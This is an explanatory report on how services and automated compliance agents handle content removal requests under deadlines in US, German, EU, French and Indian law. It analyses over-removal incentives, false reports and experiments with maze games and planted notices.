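# Automated Handling of Content Removal Requests under Legal Deadlines and False Reports

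## What do removal deadlines require, and what does an automated agent do to meet them?

Websites and apps that host other people's posts, pictures and videos receive very large numbers of removal requests, which are demands to take down or block particular material, usually on the ground that it is unlawful. The sender may be a film studio, a police officer, a court, or someone who has found a sexual picture of herself online. Older laws asked only that services respond promptly. Since 2017, legislators have often set deadlines in hours instead: 24 hours in Germany for the clearest cases, one in the European Union for terrorist material, 48 in the United States for intimate images (real or AI-generated) published without the consent of the person shown, and, since February 2026, either two or three in India.

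A service with millions of users cannot easily keep a trained person ready for every request at every hour, so software does much of the work. A compliance agent is software that reads removal requests, checks them against the law, and decides or acts on them with little or no human review. It can err by over-removal (taking down material that the law did not require the service to remove) or under-removal (leaving up material that the law did require it to remove). Identifying these errors requires ground truth, which is the correct answer to whether a request was justified, established independently of the service's own decision. The agent may be unable to distinguish a mistaken request, which is wrong in fact or law but sent in good faith or through careless automation, from a false report, which the sender knows to be untrue.

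Several of these laws rely on a safe harbour, which protects a service from liability for users' material only if the service meets set conditions. The best-known example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, whose takedown rules are in section 512 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code. If a user uploads a pirated film, the film's owner might sue the hosting service for damages. Section 512 protects the service from damages if it, among other things, names an agent to receive complaints, has a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and responds "expeditiously" to a proper notice (the DMCA's name for a removal request). The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" between creative industries and internet companies, and notes that section 512 does not require a service to monitor for infringement.

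Meeting a safe-harbour deadline is a condition of protection from liability. A service that ignores a DMCA notice commits no offence by doing so, but it loses that protection and has to defend itself in court like anyone else, where it may still win. The German, European and newer American deadlines carry penalties for missing them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman finds an intimate image of herself on an American photo-sharing site and files a removal request at nine on Monday morning. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the site must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than nine on Wednesday morning.

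Software can act at every step, starting when a request arrives. The agent records the time of receipt, works out which law applies and puts the request in a queue. Sorting matters because the same site may have both a copyright notice with no fixed deadline and an order from a French authority that it must comply with within an hour.

The agent next checks the request's validity, meaning whether it contains what the statute requires, not whether the claim is true. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires four things in writing: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, and contact details. Ordinary software does this kind of form-checking well, but the sender supplies all four items, so a false request can pass.

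The check also determines whether a deadline has started. Only a "valid" request starts the 48 hours. Under the European Union's regulation on terrorist content online, a service that cannot carry out an order because of manifest errors or missing information must ask the authority for clarification, and the one-hour deadline starts when it receives the clarification. A defective DMCA notice does not count as evidence that the service knew of an infringement. But if the notice identifies the work, the material and the sender, the service can rely on the defect only if it promptly tries to contact the sender or takes other reasonable steps to obtain a proper notice.

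The material is easy to find when the request gives an exact web address. It is harder to find when the request gives a username and a description instead, and an AI model that can compare the description with a picture becomes useful.

The system must then judge whether the woman in the picture is the one who made the request, and whether she agreed to its publication. The picture can't show whether she agreed, but a model can use the request, the image and the history of the accounts to estimate the probability that the request is well founded. The agent removes the material if that probability is above the removal threshold. A request that scores 0.6 succeeds with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.9 it fails or goes to a person. The statutes give no number for the threshold, and they also leave the designer to choose a default on expiry, which is what the system does with a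 request that is still undecided at the deadline.

Removal laws differ in how much judgement they require. The DMCA duty applies to material "claimed to be infringing", so a service can act on a proper notice without forming its own view. The TAKE IT DOWN duty likewise follows from a valid request. India's two-hour rule covers content that is "prima facie" of a listed kind, so the service must judge what the content appears to be at first sight. The German Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), known as NetzDG, required more judgement because it covered content that was actually unlawful under a list of criminal offences, including insult and defamation. ITIF's *Germany’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025) counts 22 such offences. An agent working under NetzDG had to decide questions on which courts disagree. With an EU removal order, the authority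 has already made the judgement and must include its reasons in the order.

If the agent grants a removal request, it deletes the image, hides it, or blocks it for users in one country. A careful design keeps a private copy so that the platform can restore the image later. NetzDG required networks to keep removed content for ten weeks as evidence, and the EU regulation sets a period of six months. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images, sets no storage period, and a stored copy of such an image is itself a danger to the person shown.

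The agent then looks for copies and writes to both parties, usually from a template. NetzDG required services to notify both the complainant and the uploader and give them reasons. A service that wants full protection under the DMCA must promptly tell the uploader about the removal. Under the EU regulation, the service must make information about the removal available to the uploader, unless the authority imposes secrecy for up to six weeks, which it can extend by six more. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require services to tell the uploader anything. The Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports that India's rules themselves do not require that users be told of takedown orders. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that the Punjab and Haryana High Court read such a duty into the rules in October 2026.

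The last step is an appeal, if the law provides one. Under the DMCA, the uploader can formally object to a removal by sending a counter-notice. In it, the uploader states under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service forwards the counter-notice to the sender of the original notice and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender sues first. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives no such right to the uploader in the woman's case, or to the uploader of a lawful picture that someone falsely reported.

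### How software finds copies

Services usually find copies by hash matching. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, so a service can store the hashes of removed images and compare the hash of every new upload with them, without keeping or viewing the images.

Hashes used to match pictures are either cryptographic or perceptual. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a match means, for practical purposes, that the files are identical. But anyone can avoid a match by cropping the picture or saving it again at lower quality. A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records whether each pixel's right-hand neighbour is brighter. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits, and two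 pictures match if their hashes differ in no more than, say, ten bits. This method is better at catching cropped and recompressed copies, but it also matches some different pictures that look alike. Neither kind of hash takes account of the caption, who posted the picture or why, so a news report that reproduces an unlawful image matches just as well as the original post.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to remove "known identical copies". India goes further and makes automated tools compulsory for platforms with more than five million registered users in the country (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, 2026). Its government had previously asked large platforms to "endeavour" to use such tools against material "exactly identical" to what they had already removed, but the amendment in the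 Gazette of India (2026) deleted the word "endeavour". The EU regulation sets a one-hour limit but expressly imposes no obligation to use automated tools. A service that uses them to look for terrorist content must provide safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification.

Automated copy-finding extends a removal decision, right or wrong, to every copy it finds. *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that a single order in India now triggers an automated sweep for copies. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to "100% identical copies" and not to more orders. A petition now before the Delhi High Court lists birthday greetings, wedding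 invitations and tributes that Meta blocked, with nothing in common except the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi.

Both accounts could be partly true. If an order covers one post containing a widely used photograph, and the system matches only the photograph rather than the whole post, then every harmless post with that photograph would count as an identical copy. This explanation is a guess, and it would not account for posts that share only a name. The court has not yet ruled, and the case resumes on 18 January.

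### The laws compared

| Law | Time allowed | Who can start the clock | What the request must contain | Penalty | Can the uploader object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA (US, 1998) | "Expeditiously"; no fixed hours | Copyright owner or authorised agent | Signature; the work; the material and its location; contact details; good-faith statement; statement of accuracy and, under penalty of perjury, of authority to act | Loss of safe harbour | Yes, by counter-notice |
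| NetzDG (Germany, 2017; removal duties ended 2024) | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful; generally 7 days for other unlawful content | Any user, or a complaints body | No set contents | Fine of up to €5 million, or €50 million for companies, for a faulty procedure | Not as of right in the 2017 text; review on request from 2021 |
| EU terrorist content regulation (applies since 2022) | 1 hour | A member state's competent authority | Proof of the authority's identity; reasons; exact web address; legal basis; time stamp and signature; how to appeal | Set by each state; up to 4% of global turnover for systematic or persistent failure | Yes, in court; for cross-border orders, also by asking the service's home authority for scrutiny within 48 hours |
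| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US, 2025; removal duty since May 2026) | 48 hours | The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them | Signature; location of the image; good-faith statement that it is not consensual; contact details | Penalties under the Federal Trade Commission Act; no sum in the act itself | No procedure in the act |
| India, official orders (2026) | 3 hours | A court or an authorised government officer | Court order, or reasoned notice with legal basis and location | Loss of safe harbour | No dedicated procedure; general grievance officer or court |
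| India, intimate images and impersonation (2026) | 2 hours | The person shown, or anyone on their behalf | No set contents | Loss of safe harbour | No dedicated procedure; general grievance officer or court |

Under Germany's NetzDG, a network could take longer than seven days if unlawfulness depended on a disputed fact, in which case it could first hear the uploader, or if it referred the case to a recognised self-regulation body. A single late decision did not lead to a fine. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression research group, notes that only systematic failure to remove content could be punished, and that Facebook was fined for making its complaint form too hard to find. To base a fine on particular content being unlawful, the authorities first needed a court ruling that it was. In 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act replaced NetzDG's removal duties, and it sets no general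 limit in hours for ordinary notices.

Some of the laws also protect a service that removes too much. The TAKE IT DOWN Act bars claims against a service for removing an image in good faith when its publication appeared unlawful, even if the image later turns out to be lawful. The DMCA offers similar protection, but when a service removes material after a notice, it keeps that protection only if it tells the uploader and honours any counter-notice. Under India's 2026 amendment, removing content in compliance with the rules does not endanger a service's safe harbour.

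### Who can start the clock

The risk of abuse depends more on who can start the clock, shown in the table's third column, than on the number of hours. Only an authority can start the EU's one-hour clock or India's three-hour clock. Private persons can start the DMCA's clock and India's two-hour clock, and they could also start NetzDG's. The 48-hour clock in the United States starts with a form that anyone can fill in.

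Removal orders from authorities have short deadlines, but few authorities can issue them and a service can identify the sender. An EU order carries an electronic signature or arrives through an authenticated channel, and a public register lists the authorities entitled to issue one. Except in an emergency, an authority must explain the procedure to a service at least 12 hours before sending it a first order. Software can therefore check an order's validity in seconds, largely by verifying the sender, and a malicious outsider would have to forge an official document.

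A stranger can also trigger a deadline that starts with a private complaint by typing a false name, and the law does little to deter this. Under the DMCA, someone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation owes damages to those it injures. The threat of perjury covers only the claim to represent the copyright owner, not the claim that the material infringes. The notice-and-removal section of the TAKE IT DOWN Act contains no penalty for a false request. The two-hour clause in the Government of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) requires neither a signature nor proof that the complainant speaks for the person shown. Besides sexual images, it covers "impersonation in an electronic form", including morphed pictures, so a complainant could plausibly use it against a satirical one. A nearby clause lets services develop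 safeguards against misuse, but two hours leave little time to apply them.

False reports are therefore mainly a risk for deadlines started by private complaints, while deadlines started by authorities are vulnerable to officials who exceed their powers. According to government figures that Sinha cites, Indian agencies sent platforms roughly 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, and 82% of them came from state authorities. The Punjab and Haryana case began with a police notice to Meta about a news network's Facebook page. The court set the notice aside because the officer who issued it lacked the required authority. It also ordered the page restored within 24 hours, as Mehta (2026) reports in *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders*. Under the 2026 amendment, a police notice must come from a specially authorised officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector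 General. An agent could catch a notice like this before acting on it by checking each sender against a current list of authorised officers.

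## Why would a deadline push decisions toward removal?

An agent that has checked who sent a request, and whether the request is complete, still has to decide whether to remove the material. Critics of short deadlines often argue that hurry makes services remove too much. The argument usually runs together three causes that can operate separately:

- **Unequal penalties.** A service may pay heavily for leaving up unlawful material and almost nothing for taking down lawful material.
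- **Limited time.** The service has less chance to find out whether a request is justified.
- **The default on expiry.** The service may remove everything it has not reached in time, or keep it all up.

A legislator can change one of these without changing the others. The DMCA, for example, doesn't set a deadline in hours, but it still makes keeping material riskier than removing it.

### Unequal penalties

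Suppose a service thinks that a request has probability p of being valid, here meaning that the law really does require removal. Let C_r be the cost to the service of a wrongful removal, and C_k the cost of wrongly keeping material up. Removing the material has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_r, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × C_k. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_r / (C_r + C_k)

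and the right-hand side is the removal threshold. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

Wrongly keeping an image and wrongly removing one rarely cost a service the same. If an image wrongly left up has a 1% chance of leading to a penalty of $53,088, the maximum for one violation under the Federal Trade Commission Act in 2025, then C_k is about $531. If a wrongful removal costs the service $5, mostly in staff time spent answering a complaint, the threshold for removal is 5 / 536, or about 0.9%. A service that cared only about its own costs would therefore remove an image even if it thought there was a 98% chance that the request was unfounded. This result depends heavily on the assumed 1% and $5.

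This calculation doesn't include the deadline, so a service with a month to decide would have the same threshold as one with an hour, although it could use the extra time to find out more.

The service might not bother to check a request. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a model, built with the economist Pengfei Zhang, in which a platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful. It can remove the item, keep it, or pay to learn the truth. With the costs assumed above, paying seldom makes sense. If a request has an 80% chance of being valid, removing the material without review has an expected cost of $1 (20% of $5), so a review that costs more than that loses money. Even for a request exactly at the threshold, where checking is most useful, a perfectly accurate review is worth only $4.95 to the service. Unequal penalties therefore discourage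 careful review as well as favoring removal, with or without a deadline.

Both costs in the formula are the service's own, so C_k excludes the harm to a woman whose intimate image stays online, and C_r excludes the loss to an uploader whose lawful post is removed. Counting those harms would not always raise the threshold. Two extra days online can do her lasting damage, whereas a service can restore a holiday photograph it removed by mistake. A low threshold may be right for such images. It is much harder to defend for a news report or satire, because the public also loses something when the post is removed. A service that considers only its own costs has little reason to treat these cases differently.

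A service loses little from a wrongful removal. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) calls over-removal "often a rational choice" under existing law. Services face no punishment for removing legitimate material, their terms of use usually disclaim responsibility for it, and few uploaders can afford to sue. Uploaders also seldom object, so most mistakes don't even give the service a complaint to read. *Enforcement Through the Network* (McMillan, 2019) similarly notes that NetzDG, when it came into force, imposed fines for failing to remove material but no consequences for removing too much. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's protection for good-faith removals pushes C_r still closer to zero.

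### Limited time

A time limit can cause errors in either direction, because a hurried reviewer can miss the caption that makes a picture lawful just as easily as the detail that makes it unlawful.

Haste can increase both wrongful removals and wrongful refusals, so a shortage of time does not in itself favour removal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 800 are valid and 200 are unfounded. Careful reviewers wrongly grant 10% of the unfounded requests and wrongly reject 5% of the valid ones, so they make 20 wrongful removals and leave 40 harmful items up. If haste doubles both error rates, they make 40 wrongful removals and leave 80 harmful items up. Most of the extra errors in this example are therefore harmful items left up.

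A deadline pushes a service toward removal when there is too little time to assess the material and the penalty is greater for wrongly keeping an item than for wrongly removing it. Fiala and Husovec model this as a game between a service and an uploader, in which the service receives a notice and has to decide quickly. If it has too little time to study the material, it regards "lawful" and "unlawful" as equally likely. Each item it wrongly keeps adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing everything it earned over five rounds, while a wrongful removal doesn't add to that risk.

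The uploader can object, but has little reason to. An objection costs two tokens (the game's currency) and has a 25% chance of getting the service to reconsider, a figure that Fiala and Husovec consider optimistic. A successful objection saves the uploader four tokens, so the uploader pays two tokens for an expected gain of at most one. The game therefore has only one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can gain by changing alone. In it, an uninformed service removes the material whatever the truth is, and the uploader stays silent.

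More time would help here, though less than one might hope. A service that knows the material is unlawful removes it. But a service that knows the material is *lawful* gains nothing by keeping it, because the uploader won't object either way, so removing and keeping are equally good choices for it. Full information makes correct decisions possible in this model without making them profitable. (Fiala and Husovec also had students play the game for money.)

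### The default on expiry

So far we have assumed that every request receives a decision. In practice, a queue may hold more requests than anyone can review before the deadline, and then the default action for unreviewed requests matters a great deal.

Suppose the same careful reviewers can check only a random 600 of the same 1,000 requests before the deadline. Those 600 will include 480 valid requests and 120 unfounded ones. The reviewers wrongly reject 24 of the valid requests and wrongly grant 12 of the unfounded ones. That leaves 320 valid and 80 unfounded requests unread. Every input is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

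| Situation (all inputs assumed) | Lawful items removed | Harmful items left up |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline, all 1,000 reviewed carefully | 20 | 40 |
| All 1,000 reviewed in haste, error rates doubled | 40 | 80 |
| 600 reviewed, the rest removed | 92 | 24 |
| 600 reviewed, the rest kept up | 12 | 344 |
| 400 false reports added, 600 reviewed, the rest removed | about 369 | about 17 |
| 400 false reports added, 600 reviewed, the rest kept up | about 26 | about 474 |

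If the service removes every item it has not reviewed, it takes down 92 lawful items, 80 of them because of this default rather than reviewer error. It also leaves up fewer harmful items than a full review would, because reviewers would wrongly reject some of the valid requests that the default grants. With the same reviewers, requests and deadline, a service that keeps every unreviewed item removes only 12 lawful items but leaves 344 people's valid requests unmet.

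Removing by default may be reasonable in this queue. Compared with keeping by default, it prevents 320 harmful items from being left up but causes 80 wrongful removals. Keeping would be the better default only if one wrongful removal mattered more than four times as much as one harmful item left up. The threshold formula gives the same answer, since an unread request in this queue has an 80% chance of being valid.

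Suppose someone adds 400 false reports to the queue, while the reviewers can still check only 600 requests out of what are now 1,400. About 343 unfounded requests go unread. If the service removes the content in unread requests by default, wrongful removals rise from 92 to about 369. Keeping that content by default prevents most of these removals, but the false reports still use up the reviewers' time, so the number of harmful items left up rises from 344 to about 474. False reports therefore do damage under either default, and the default determines whether uploaders or genuine complainants bear most of it.

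Such an attack lowers the share of valid requests from 80% to 57%. With equal costs, that drop would give the service some reason to reconsider removing unread material, but with the 0.9% threshold it has almost none. The queue would need roughly 85,000 unfounded requests alongside the 800 valid ones before keeping unread material cost the service less than removing it.

Unlike the service in the example, a real one need not treat all unread requests alike, because software can score each request on arrival. The service could send the doubtful requests to reviewers and let the agent decide the clear ones. That would do better than either default in the table if the scores were reasonably accurate and the service had a reason to care about both kinds of error.

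### The French ruling of 2020

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, reviewed a law that combined a short deadline with one-sided penalties and no limit on the number of reports. The law was known as the Avia law, after its main sponsor, Laetitia Avia. Parliament adopted it on 13 May 2020, and more than 60 senators referred it to the court before the president could sign it (Library of Congress, *France*, 2020).

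The law would have given large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hateful or sexual content after anyone reported it. Hosts and publishers of every size would have had one hour to remove terrorist content or sexual images of children after the administration told them to. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2020-801 DC du 18 juin 2020* (2020) struck down both duties, for different reasons.

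The court noted that the 24-hour duty required platforms to examine everything people reported, because no judge had to approve a report first. Platforms had to check each item against a long list of offences, not only the one named in the report, and some of those offences depend on legal technicalities or the context of a remark. Given that difficulty, and the risk of numerous and possibly unfounded reports, the court considered 24 hours particularly short. Platforms also risked a €250,000 fine for each failure, beginning with the first. The clause meant to excuse them was too unclear to apply, and no clause excused a platform that received many reports at once. The court concluded that the duty could only encourage platforms to remove reported content "whether or not it is manifestly unlawful", according to the English translation that Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament,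 published with *Französisches Gesetz über illegale Online-Inhalte für verfassungswidrig erklärt*.

The court's reasoning is close to that behind the threshold formula, without the numbers. It objected to the combination of a 24-hour deadline, hard questions, few barriers to reporting and a fine for every miss. It did not hold that 24 hours is always too short.

In its *Observations du gouvernement* (2020), the French government had defended the law and called the risk of excessive removal "une conjecture". It was right in one respect. The law had never been in force, so nobody could show that it had caused a platform to remove anything, and the court was ruling on incentives alone.

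The government also argued that a day is enough to recognise a racist insult or the denial of a genocide, and that large platforms already handled almost 90% of hate-speech reports within 24 hours under a voluntary European code. But that figure doesn't measure how often their decisions were right. A better argument was that the duty covered only "manifestly" unlawful content, so a platform could never face punishment for keeping something ambiguous. If platforms had trusted this, C_k would have been close to zero for doubtful posts, and platforms could safely have left those posts up. But they would still have had to decide within a day which posts a criminal court would later call ambiguous.

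The law also had safeguards against over-removal. According to Revue Politique, a person who sent an abusive report faced up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, and the broadcasting regulator was to watch for both excessive and insufficient removals. The court discussed neither safeguard in its reasons on the 24-hour duty. This omission matters because a credible penalty for false reports would shrink the queue, and a regulator that punished over-removal would raise C_r.

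The one-hour duty raised another problem. The government pointed out that a host receiving an official order doesn't have to evaluate the content, only block an address, which any host can do in an hour. This fairly answers the worry about rushed judgement. But the court objected that the administration alone decided what was unlawful, that an appeal did not suspend the order, and that an hour left no time to get a decision from a judge before the host had to comply or risk a year in prison and a €250,000 fine. Even a careful host would therefore have to carry out an official's mistaken order.

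Breyer expected the same reasoning to threaten the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which was then still under negotiation. But the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2022-841 DC du 13 août 2022* (2022) upheld the French law that put the EU's one-hour orders into effect, with the same prison term and maximum fine as in 2020. The one-hour limit came from the EU regulation, which the court would not review, but it did examine the penalties and the fact that an appeal did not suspend an order. This time an order had to give detailed reasons and fit a precise definition of terrorist content, with exceptions for journalism, art and research. An independent official received a copy of every order and could challenge a faulty one in court, and a judge had to rule on any challenge within 72 hours. A host committed no offence if an order contained obvious errors or was impossible to carry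 out.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'Etat, then considered the one-hour deadline directly, after the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and five other organisations challenged the decree that applied the law. In *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2025), the court accepted that nobody could get an order suspended within an hour, but considered the deadline justified by the immediate risk from terrorist content.

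### What pushes the other way

Services do have reasons to keep material up. The French government itself said that a platform may leave unlawful content online because it attracts visitors and advertising revenue. Fiala and Husovec add that some wrongful removals bring bad publicity, which hurts most when a company presents itself as a champion of free speech. They give Google as an example of a company that seems to respond to such pressures. Under Europe's "right to be forgotten", people can ask search engines to delist results about them that are inaccurate or no longer relevant, and Google disputes many of these requests, including in court. They suggest that Google resists because gaps in its search results would make the product worse.

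These pressures raise C_r in the formula. If a wrongful removal cost the service $500 instead of $5, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 0.9% to 48.5%. One ordinary user's post is unlikely to be worth $500 to a large platform, but a popular channel or a newspaper's page might be. If so, reputation and revenue protect prominent uploaders much better than obscure ones.

Platforms can also have commercial reasons to remove material. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) summarises a model of copyright filters in which users value original material, so a platform may have reason to invest in filtering out copies even without legal pressure.

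Fines that apply only to systematic failure, as under NetzDG, lower C_k, because one wrongly kept post should then cost a network very little. The chance of a fine matters as much as its size, but McMillan infers from the size that companies had an incentive to remove anything reported. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of a penalty from 1% to 0.01% also raises the threshold to 48.5%.

That protection may be weaker for a service that relies on a compliance agent. Human reviewers make scattered mistakes, but an agent applies the same rule to every similar request, so a wrong rule can produce thousands of identical errors. A regulator could reasonably call those errors systematic. A cautious service might therefore set the agent's threshold for removal low, even though no single mistake would lead to a fine.

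Legislators could also regulate the requests themselves. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* presents a model in which both the platform's filter and the copyright owner's monitoring make mistakes. It recommends giving copyright owners a reason to consider fair use (lawful copying without permission, as in some parodies and reviews) before they send a notice. It also recommends ending the safe harbour for platforms that promptly remove material after a notice. Presumably a platform would then have less reason to remove material on demand, since doing so would no longer give it immunity.

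A penalty for keeping unlawful material does not have to cause over-removal. *Foundations for Platform Liability* disputes both the assumption that liability inevitably deters lawful activity and the assumption that market incentives are enough without it. The formula is compatible with both objections. A higher C_k always lowers the threshold, but a service that ignored valid requests because the material was profitable may have started with a threshold that was too high.

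## What happens in tests where the right answer is known?

Outsiders can often see that a service removed something, but they can seldom tell whether it should have. Some researchers therefore use a laboratory game in which every question has a known answer. Others post material whose legal status they know, report it themselves, and record what the service does. Most of these tests provide more evidence about penalties than about time.

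### The maze game

Fiala and Husovec tested their model of over-removal on 148 social-science students at Tilburg University in 2018 and 2019. The instructions never mentioned websites, notices or law. One student played the service (the "provider") and had 15 seconds to say whether a maze had a way through. "Yes" stood for removing an item and "no" for keeping it up. A second student played the uploader (the "creator") and had 30 seconds with the same maze, because uploaders usually know their own material better than a service does. About half the mazes had a way through, so guessing would be wrong about half the time.

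The payoffs followed the model. A "yes" cost the creator four tokens, and only a wrong "no" put the provider's earnings at risk. Each player started every round with ten tokens, worth two euros, so a provider who kept them all had 50 at stake over five rounds. Each wrong "no" raised the risk by ten percentage points, which cost the provider about five tokens on average. In the threshold formula, C_k was therefore about five and C_r was zero, so the removal threshold was zero. A provider who cared only about tokens should have answered "yes" whenever there was any doubt.

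Everyone played 15 rounds under these rules, then changed partners and played 15 more. For 72 of the students, the rules stayed the same. In their last 15 rounds, 42% of the providers' first decisions were wrong, and 72% of those errors were removals. The providers removed about 57% of the items they should have kept, and kept about 26% of the items they should have removed. Creators objected to only 12% of removals, and only one objection led a provider to change an answer.

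This is a strong bias, though weaker than the model predicts. A provider who couldn't solve any of the mazes should have answered "yes" every time, but these students answered "yes" 65% of the time. Some of the "no" answers probably came from students who were sure the maze had no way through. Others may have come from students who gambled or wanted to get the puzzle right.

The providers also did worse as the experiment went on. Their error rate was 28% in the first 15 rounds, when 59% of the errors were removals. Fiala and Husovec take this as evidence that the providers learned to play safe. That is plausible, since nobody told them the correct answers and they could learn only which answers earned them money. But the later mazes may also have been harder. Most of a separate group of students could solve ten of the mazes, and seven of those came from the first half of the experiment. Harder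 mazes would leave providers unsure more often, and the penalties would then push them towards "yes".

### Adding an outside dispute body

The other 76 students played their second half with one extra rule. If an objection failed, the creator could take the case to an outside dispute body for a fee of five tokens. If the creator won, the provider had to reverse the decision and pay the creator eight tokens. After a wrongful removal, a creator who did nothing finished the round with six tokens, and one who went to the dispute body and won finished with 11. A creator who lost there finished one token in debt, which discouraged hopeless complaints.

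Under this rule, if the creator knew that a removal was wrong and fought it, there was a 75% chance that the provider would have to pay the eight tokens without getting to reconsider. In the other 25% of cases, the provider could reverse its answer at no cost. This raised C_r from zero to about six tokens, while C_k stayed at about five, so the removal threshold rose from zero to roughly 55%.

| Last 15 rounds | No dispute body | Dispute body |
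|---|---|---|
| First decisions that were wrong | 42% | about 37% |
| Items wrongly removed, as a share of those that should have stayed | about 57% | about 37% |
| Items wrongly kept, as a share of those that should have gone | about 26% | about 38% |
| Removals that the creator objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average tokens per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
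| Creator's average tokens per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

With the dispute body in place, errors split almost equally between removing too much and removing too little. Chance differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain this, because in the first half, when everyone had the same rules, the students who later got the dispute body had removed slightly more than the others (67% of items against 59%).

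The providers' judgement hardly improved, however. They wrongly removed fewer items but left up more that should have been removed, and the small fall in total errors could be due to chance. Fiala and Husovec acknowledge they can't show that first decisions became more accurate overall. With the dispute body, accuracy rose from 61% to 74% on the easier mazes but stayed about the same on the difficult ones (56% without it and 55% with it). This is presumably because a provider who can't solve a maze in 15 seconds still can't solve it when mistakes cost more.

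Correct final outcomes rose from 58% to 75%, mostly because the dispute body overturned decisions. Creators brought it 90 cases and won 58. But the researchers programmed it never to make a mistake, so its rulings could only improve the results. A real body would sometimes be wrong, and would take weeks to decide a case that the game settled instantly. The European Commission later included a similar arrangement in its proposal for the Digital Services Act.

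Providers in both groups had 15 seconds per maze, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of incentives, not the effect of a deadline. The design needed the time limit to keep providers unsure, because penalties can only sway people who are unsure. The main experiment didn't test how much of the bias would remain if providers had a minute per maze.

The game also leaves out most of what makes removal requests difficult. Half the mazes had a way through, whereas a real service may receive mostly valid requests or mostly bad ones. The providers couldn't buy more time, and wrongful removals didn't lose them customers or bring bad publicity.

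### Planted notices from 2003 to 2017

Researchers had been testing real companies long before this by posting lawful material and then complaining about it. In 2003, three researchers at Oxford posted a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, on two websites, one hosted by a large British internet provider and the other by an American one. They then complained to both providers on behalf of the chairman of the fictitious John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. Ahlert (2004) recounts in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that the British provider took the chapter down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions.

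The American provider asked the complainant to declare good faith, and the researchers stopped there because the declaration would have been fraudulent. According to *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004), they thought the company might have removed the chapter if they had continued, since nothing suggested that its staff had looked at the page. The formalities of American law might therefore not have stopped a complainant who was willing to lie in a formal declaration. A later review by Erickson and Kretschmer overstates the result when it says that providers removed the material in "nearly all cases", since there were only two cases and the chapter stayed up in one of them.

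Nas, who worked for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger version with ten providers in the Netherlands. The text was an 1871 essay by Multatuli, one of the country's most famous authors, with a public-domain notice at the bottom of the page. The complaint came from a Hotmail account in the name of an invented society. European law required hosts to act "expeditiously" once they knew of unlawful material, but set no fixed deadline.

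Seven of the ten providers removed the essay. One did so within three hours and told its customer that the infringement was "a fact". Another sent the complainant the customer's address, date of birth and telephone number, unrequested, and removed the page soon afterwards. Two others first sent the complainant a questionnaire asking for identification and proof. Nas returned it with the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and no new argument. Both companies then told the customer to take the page down, apparently having checked only that someone had filled in the form.

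Only two of the three remaining providers kept the essay up for a good reason. UPC replied that it couldn't verify a complaint from an anonymous Hotmail address, and a lawyer for XS4ALL pointed out that the author had died in 1887. (Nas had worked for XS4ALL until 2002 and still advised it, but writes that it received no special treatment.) The third, Freeler, never dealt with the complaint, and counts as a success only because the essay was lawful. The same neglect would have left unlawful material online, so a test that plants only lawful material can't distinguish a careful host from a negligent one.

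The providers had little information from the customer's side, because Nas had decided in advance that the fictitious customer would never reply. Several gave the customer a day or two to respond and removed the page when they heard nothing, although the law set no such deadline. Nas expected that most real customers would have answered or taken the text down themselves if they had enough time. The 70% figure therefore describes what hosts do when the uploader stays silent. Even if the ten providers had been a random sample of Dutch hosts, which they were not, the true share of hosts that remove the page in that situation could have been anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

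Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent search engines and hosts when new Indian rules gave them 36 hours to disable unlawful material. Dara judged that six of the seven removed more than they should have. The rules banned vaguely defined categories such as "disparaging" material, so this judgment was partly a legal opinion and is less certain than a finding that a copyright has expired.

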